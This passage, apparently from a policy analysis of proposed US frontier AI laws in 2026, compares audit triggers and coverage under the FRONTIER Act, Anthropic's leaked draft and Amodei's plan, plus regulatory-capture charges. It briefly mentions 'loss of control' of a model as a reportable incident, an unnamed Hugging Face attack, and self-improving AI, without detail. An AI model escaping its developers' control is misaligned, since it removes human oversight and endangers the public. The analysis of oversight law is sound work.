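| Revenue | 224 | 134 | 121 | 694 |
| Compute | 271 | 91 | 63 | 651 |
| Check every developer | 2,188 | 388 | 39 | 360 |

When an audit costs $10 million, the revenue rule is cheapest because it covers the fewest companies. At $1 million the compute rule is cheapest, and at $100,000 checking everyone is cheapest. That last result depends on B falling as well as C. If better tools saved the auditors' time but not the developers', so that C fell to $100,000 and B stayed at $1 million, checking everyone would cost $208 million and the compute rule $73 million.

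In the last column, 28 more developers have become dangerous, all of them too small for the revenue and compute rules to cover. Checking everyone then costs least even at ordinary prices, and the revenue rule drops from second place to last. The ownership rule does slightly better than the revenue rule only because I assumed that seven of the 28 are Chinese-owned. If only five were, the ownership rule would still be last.

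The result is very sensitive to D, which people disagree about most. At ordinary audit prices with 12 dangerous developers, the revenue rule is cheapest, at $26 million, if the disaster risk is one in 10,000, but checking everyone is cheapest if the risk is one in 100. People who agree on every fact about auditing can therefore still want different triggers because they disagree about the risk.

The expression also assumes that auditing a dangerous developer removes all the danger. If audits removed only half, the compute rule would cost $181 million and the revenue rule $194 million, so the choice between them would matter less than the quality of the audits. If three of the 12 dangerous developers were beyond the regulator's reach, $60 million of expected harm would remain under any rule.

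A combination can have a lower total cost than any of the four rules alone. If every developer takes a quick test that costs each side $100,000, and the 12 that fail then get an ordinary audit, the total is about $51 million, compared with $91 million for the best single rule at the same prices. But nobody yet has a quick test that is reliable enough, or the legal power to make 200 companies take it. The proposals now before US lawmakers are also combinations, but most use size as the filter.

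### Voluntary testing

The lightest arrangement, President Trump's executive order of June 2026, is already in place. It relies on voluntary testing, so it needs no trigger and imposes almost nothing on harmless firms. Of the five developers, the large laboratory would probably take part because it has a reputation and government customers to protect. The start-up and the internal-use firm have little reason to volunteer, and the testing framework that the White House agreed on with developers exempts open models that are already public.

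Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, defends light rules of this general kind and argues that Congress can address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Amodei, by contrast, wanted the order to go further and make testing mandatory for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). ARI complains that the administration regularly blocks releases on criteria it does not specify. If so, companies face an informal veto that is less predictable than a law.

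### The FRONTIER Act

The coverage test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers: frontier developers, "large" developers and "very large" developers. The size thresholds are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months for "large" developers, and $5 billion and $10 billion for "very large" ones. The calculation is redone on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could move up a tier mid-year instead of waiting for a new calendar year, as it does under the state laws.

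Duties increase with each tier. Frontier and large developers have much the same duties as under the Illinois law, including a yearly outside audit for large developers, but a large developer's safety framework must also meet federal minimum requirements. Very large developers must also hire a licensed private body, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

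The table compares this with Anthropic's June framework and ARI's blueprint. Anthropic would cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. ARI would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

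| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | ARI's blueprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large US laboratory | Very large: licensed verifier | Covered | Covered |
| Open-weight laboratory | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Relocated firm | Large: yearly audit | Not covered | Covered |
| Distilling start-up | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Internal-use firm | Large: yearly audit | Covered | Covered |

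None of the three proposals covers the open-weight laboratory or the start-up. Anthropic's lower compute threshold would cover the Chinese laboratory, but its size test would exempt the laboratory.

Two provisions of the FRONTIER Act would be useful in the other rules. A privately held large developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years, so the relocated firm might have to name its former Chinese shareholders. "Loss of control" of a model is also a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt. The bill does not define the phrase, but this provision would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's law.

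Other details are weaker. The internal-use firm spends too little to count as very large, so an auditor would check that it follows its own framework, but nobody would have to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Read literally, the definition of "affiliate" covers only companies linked through an intermediary. It would leave out a parent that owned a developer directly, which looks like a drafting error.

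Very large developers' safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier put a model's benefits at $50 billion and its risk at a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would not accept a 1 percent chance of such a disaster, however useful the model.

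The bill's supporters emphasise uniformity. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters praises clear national standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". But the bill would bar states from imposing their own disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as the kind of law this clause targets.

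### Licensed private regulators

The FRONTIER Act's top tier resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The government would set the required outcomes, and each regulator would write its own detailed rules for achieving them, competing for clients by finding better or cheaper methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fell short.

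The bill follows much of this. A regulator applying for a licence submits its own tests, metrics and methods, and the Commerce Department decides whether they are adequate. Officials must be able to revoke the licence if models the regulator verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the regulator had reported the problem and the developer failed to act. This approach is attractive because specialists can update their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government needs only enough staff to supervise a few regulators, not to examine every model.

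This arrangement works best where the government can measure outcomes. For driverless cars, it could set a maximum number of injuries per million miles and compare the injury rates of each regulator's clients. There have been no frontier AI catastrophes to count, so officials would have to judge a private regulator mainly by its methods, which requires the expertise they hoped to delegate.

The market would also be tiny. If five very large companies each paid $5 million a year and three verifiers split the work equally, each verifier would earn about $8.3 million, and losing one client would cut its income by 60 percent. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that left only two verifiers. The bill counters verifiers' dependence on clients with conflict-of-interest rules, but it weakens another incentive to be careful by making licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe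 except for wilful misconduct.

ARI would start with government examiners instead, because it thinks no healthy market in verification exists yet. Private verifiers, some of them assigned by the government, could later check whether a developer follows its framework, but the government would always judge whether the framework is good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's June proposal for specifying the override of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods and assessors on which everything else depended.

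### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), under the bill evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

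Critics object mainly to the evaluators. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had foreseen this in its June framework, which suggested rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random. The draft also overrides state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen its rules if they proved too weak.

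The other dispute is over who can stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block it, and the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

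The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. If the blocked model brought in half of the large laboratory's $20 billion a year, a mistaken 45-day order would cost the laboratory about $1.2 billion in revenue. ARI proposes instead that an emergency order take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

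Anthropic has reasons to want a judge involved, after the June order that led it to shut off two of its models. Mowshowitz therefore reads the draft as the work of a company that fears rules enforced against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses that fear by making its procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Officials could still restrict a model for another reason, such as export control.

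Hashim also credits the draft with improvements over the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would revise it.

Neither bill does much about the distilling start-up. A FRONTIER Act order would extend to models developed after the order and trained in substantial part on a blocked model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, so a start-up that copied the model on its own might have a good defence.

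### Amodei's November outline

On November 30, Amodei published a tougher plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

Its largest change is when duties begin. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a commentary on the essay, that developers would have to assess every frontier model when training or internal use starts. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine each model, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh compares this to a licence to train. Of the five developers, the internal-use firm would be affected most, because it never releases its model and so other rules could not use a release as a checkpoint.

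Amodei would also use tested capability to decide how strict the rules should be. A model that reached a dangerous level of ability would need matching safeguards before its developer could continue. In September he was open to limiting the compute companies use to improve their models, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward better safety work. Thresholds also bring back the incentive Karnofsky described for developers not to look for dangerous capabilities. Outside testers and evaluators working inside the company would reduce that incentive, provided the company does not choose them.

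The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days while Anthropic adopted 14. That gap shows how competition weakens a voluntary rule. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. An outsider could hardly verify a waiting period because it depends on how employees use a model inside the company, so this duty needs resident evaluators more than any other.

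On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had applied the term to Amodei's November plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a National Review article, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei, a chief executive who wants the government to impose his own proposals on all his competitors. Amodei had acknowledged the accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that Anthropic had supported regulation even when doing so drew such charges.

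One version of the charge is that heavy rules keep small rivals out. None of the three coverage tests in the table reaches the start-up, which counts against this. But Congress could lower the size thresholds if dangerous abilities spread, and a $1 million audit would then cost the start-up 20 percent of its revenue and the large laboratory 0.005 percent. Strict rules on distillation would also affect low-cost competitors first. And Anthropic already has resident evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a company that has none.

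Another version is that companies write a weak federal law to displace stronger state ones. Anthropic's leaked draft fits this description better than its other proposals. The November outline does not fit, because Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and would not let compliance protect companies from lawsuits. The outline would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Both documents came from Anthropic within seven weeks, so legislators have reason to read the text of whatever bill it finally supports.

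LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees in July. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects a Democratic House and Senate to be more willing to legislate. Londono points out that a bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light rules, which takes two-thirds of both houses to override.
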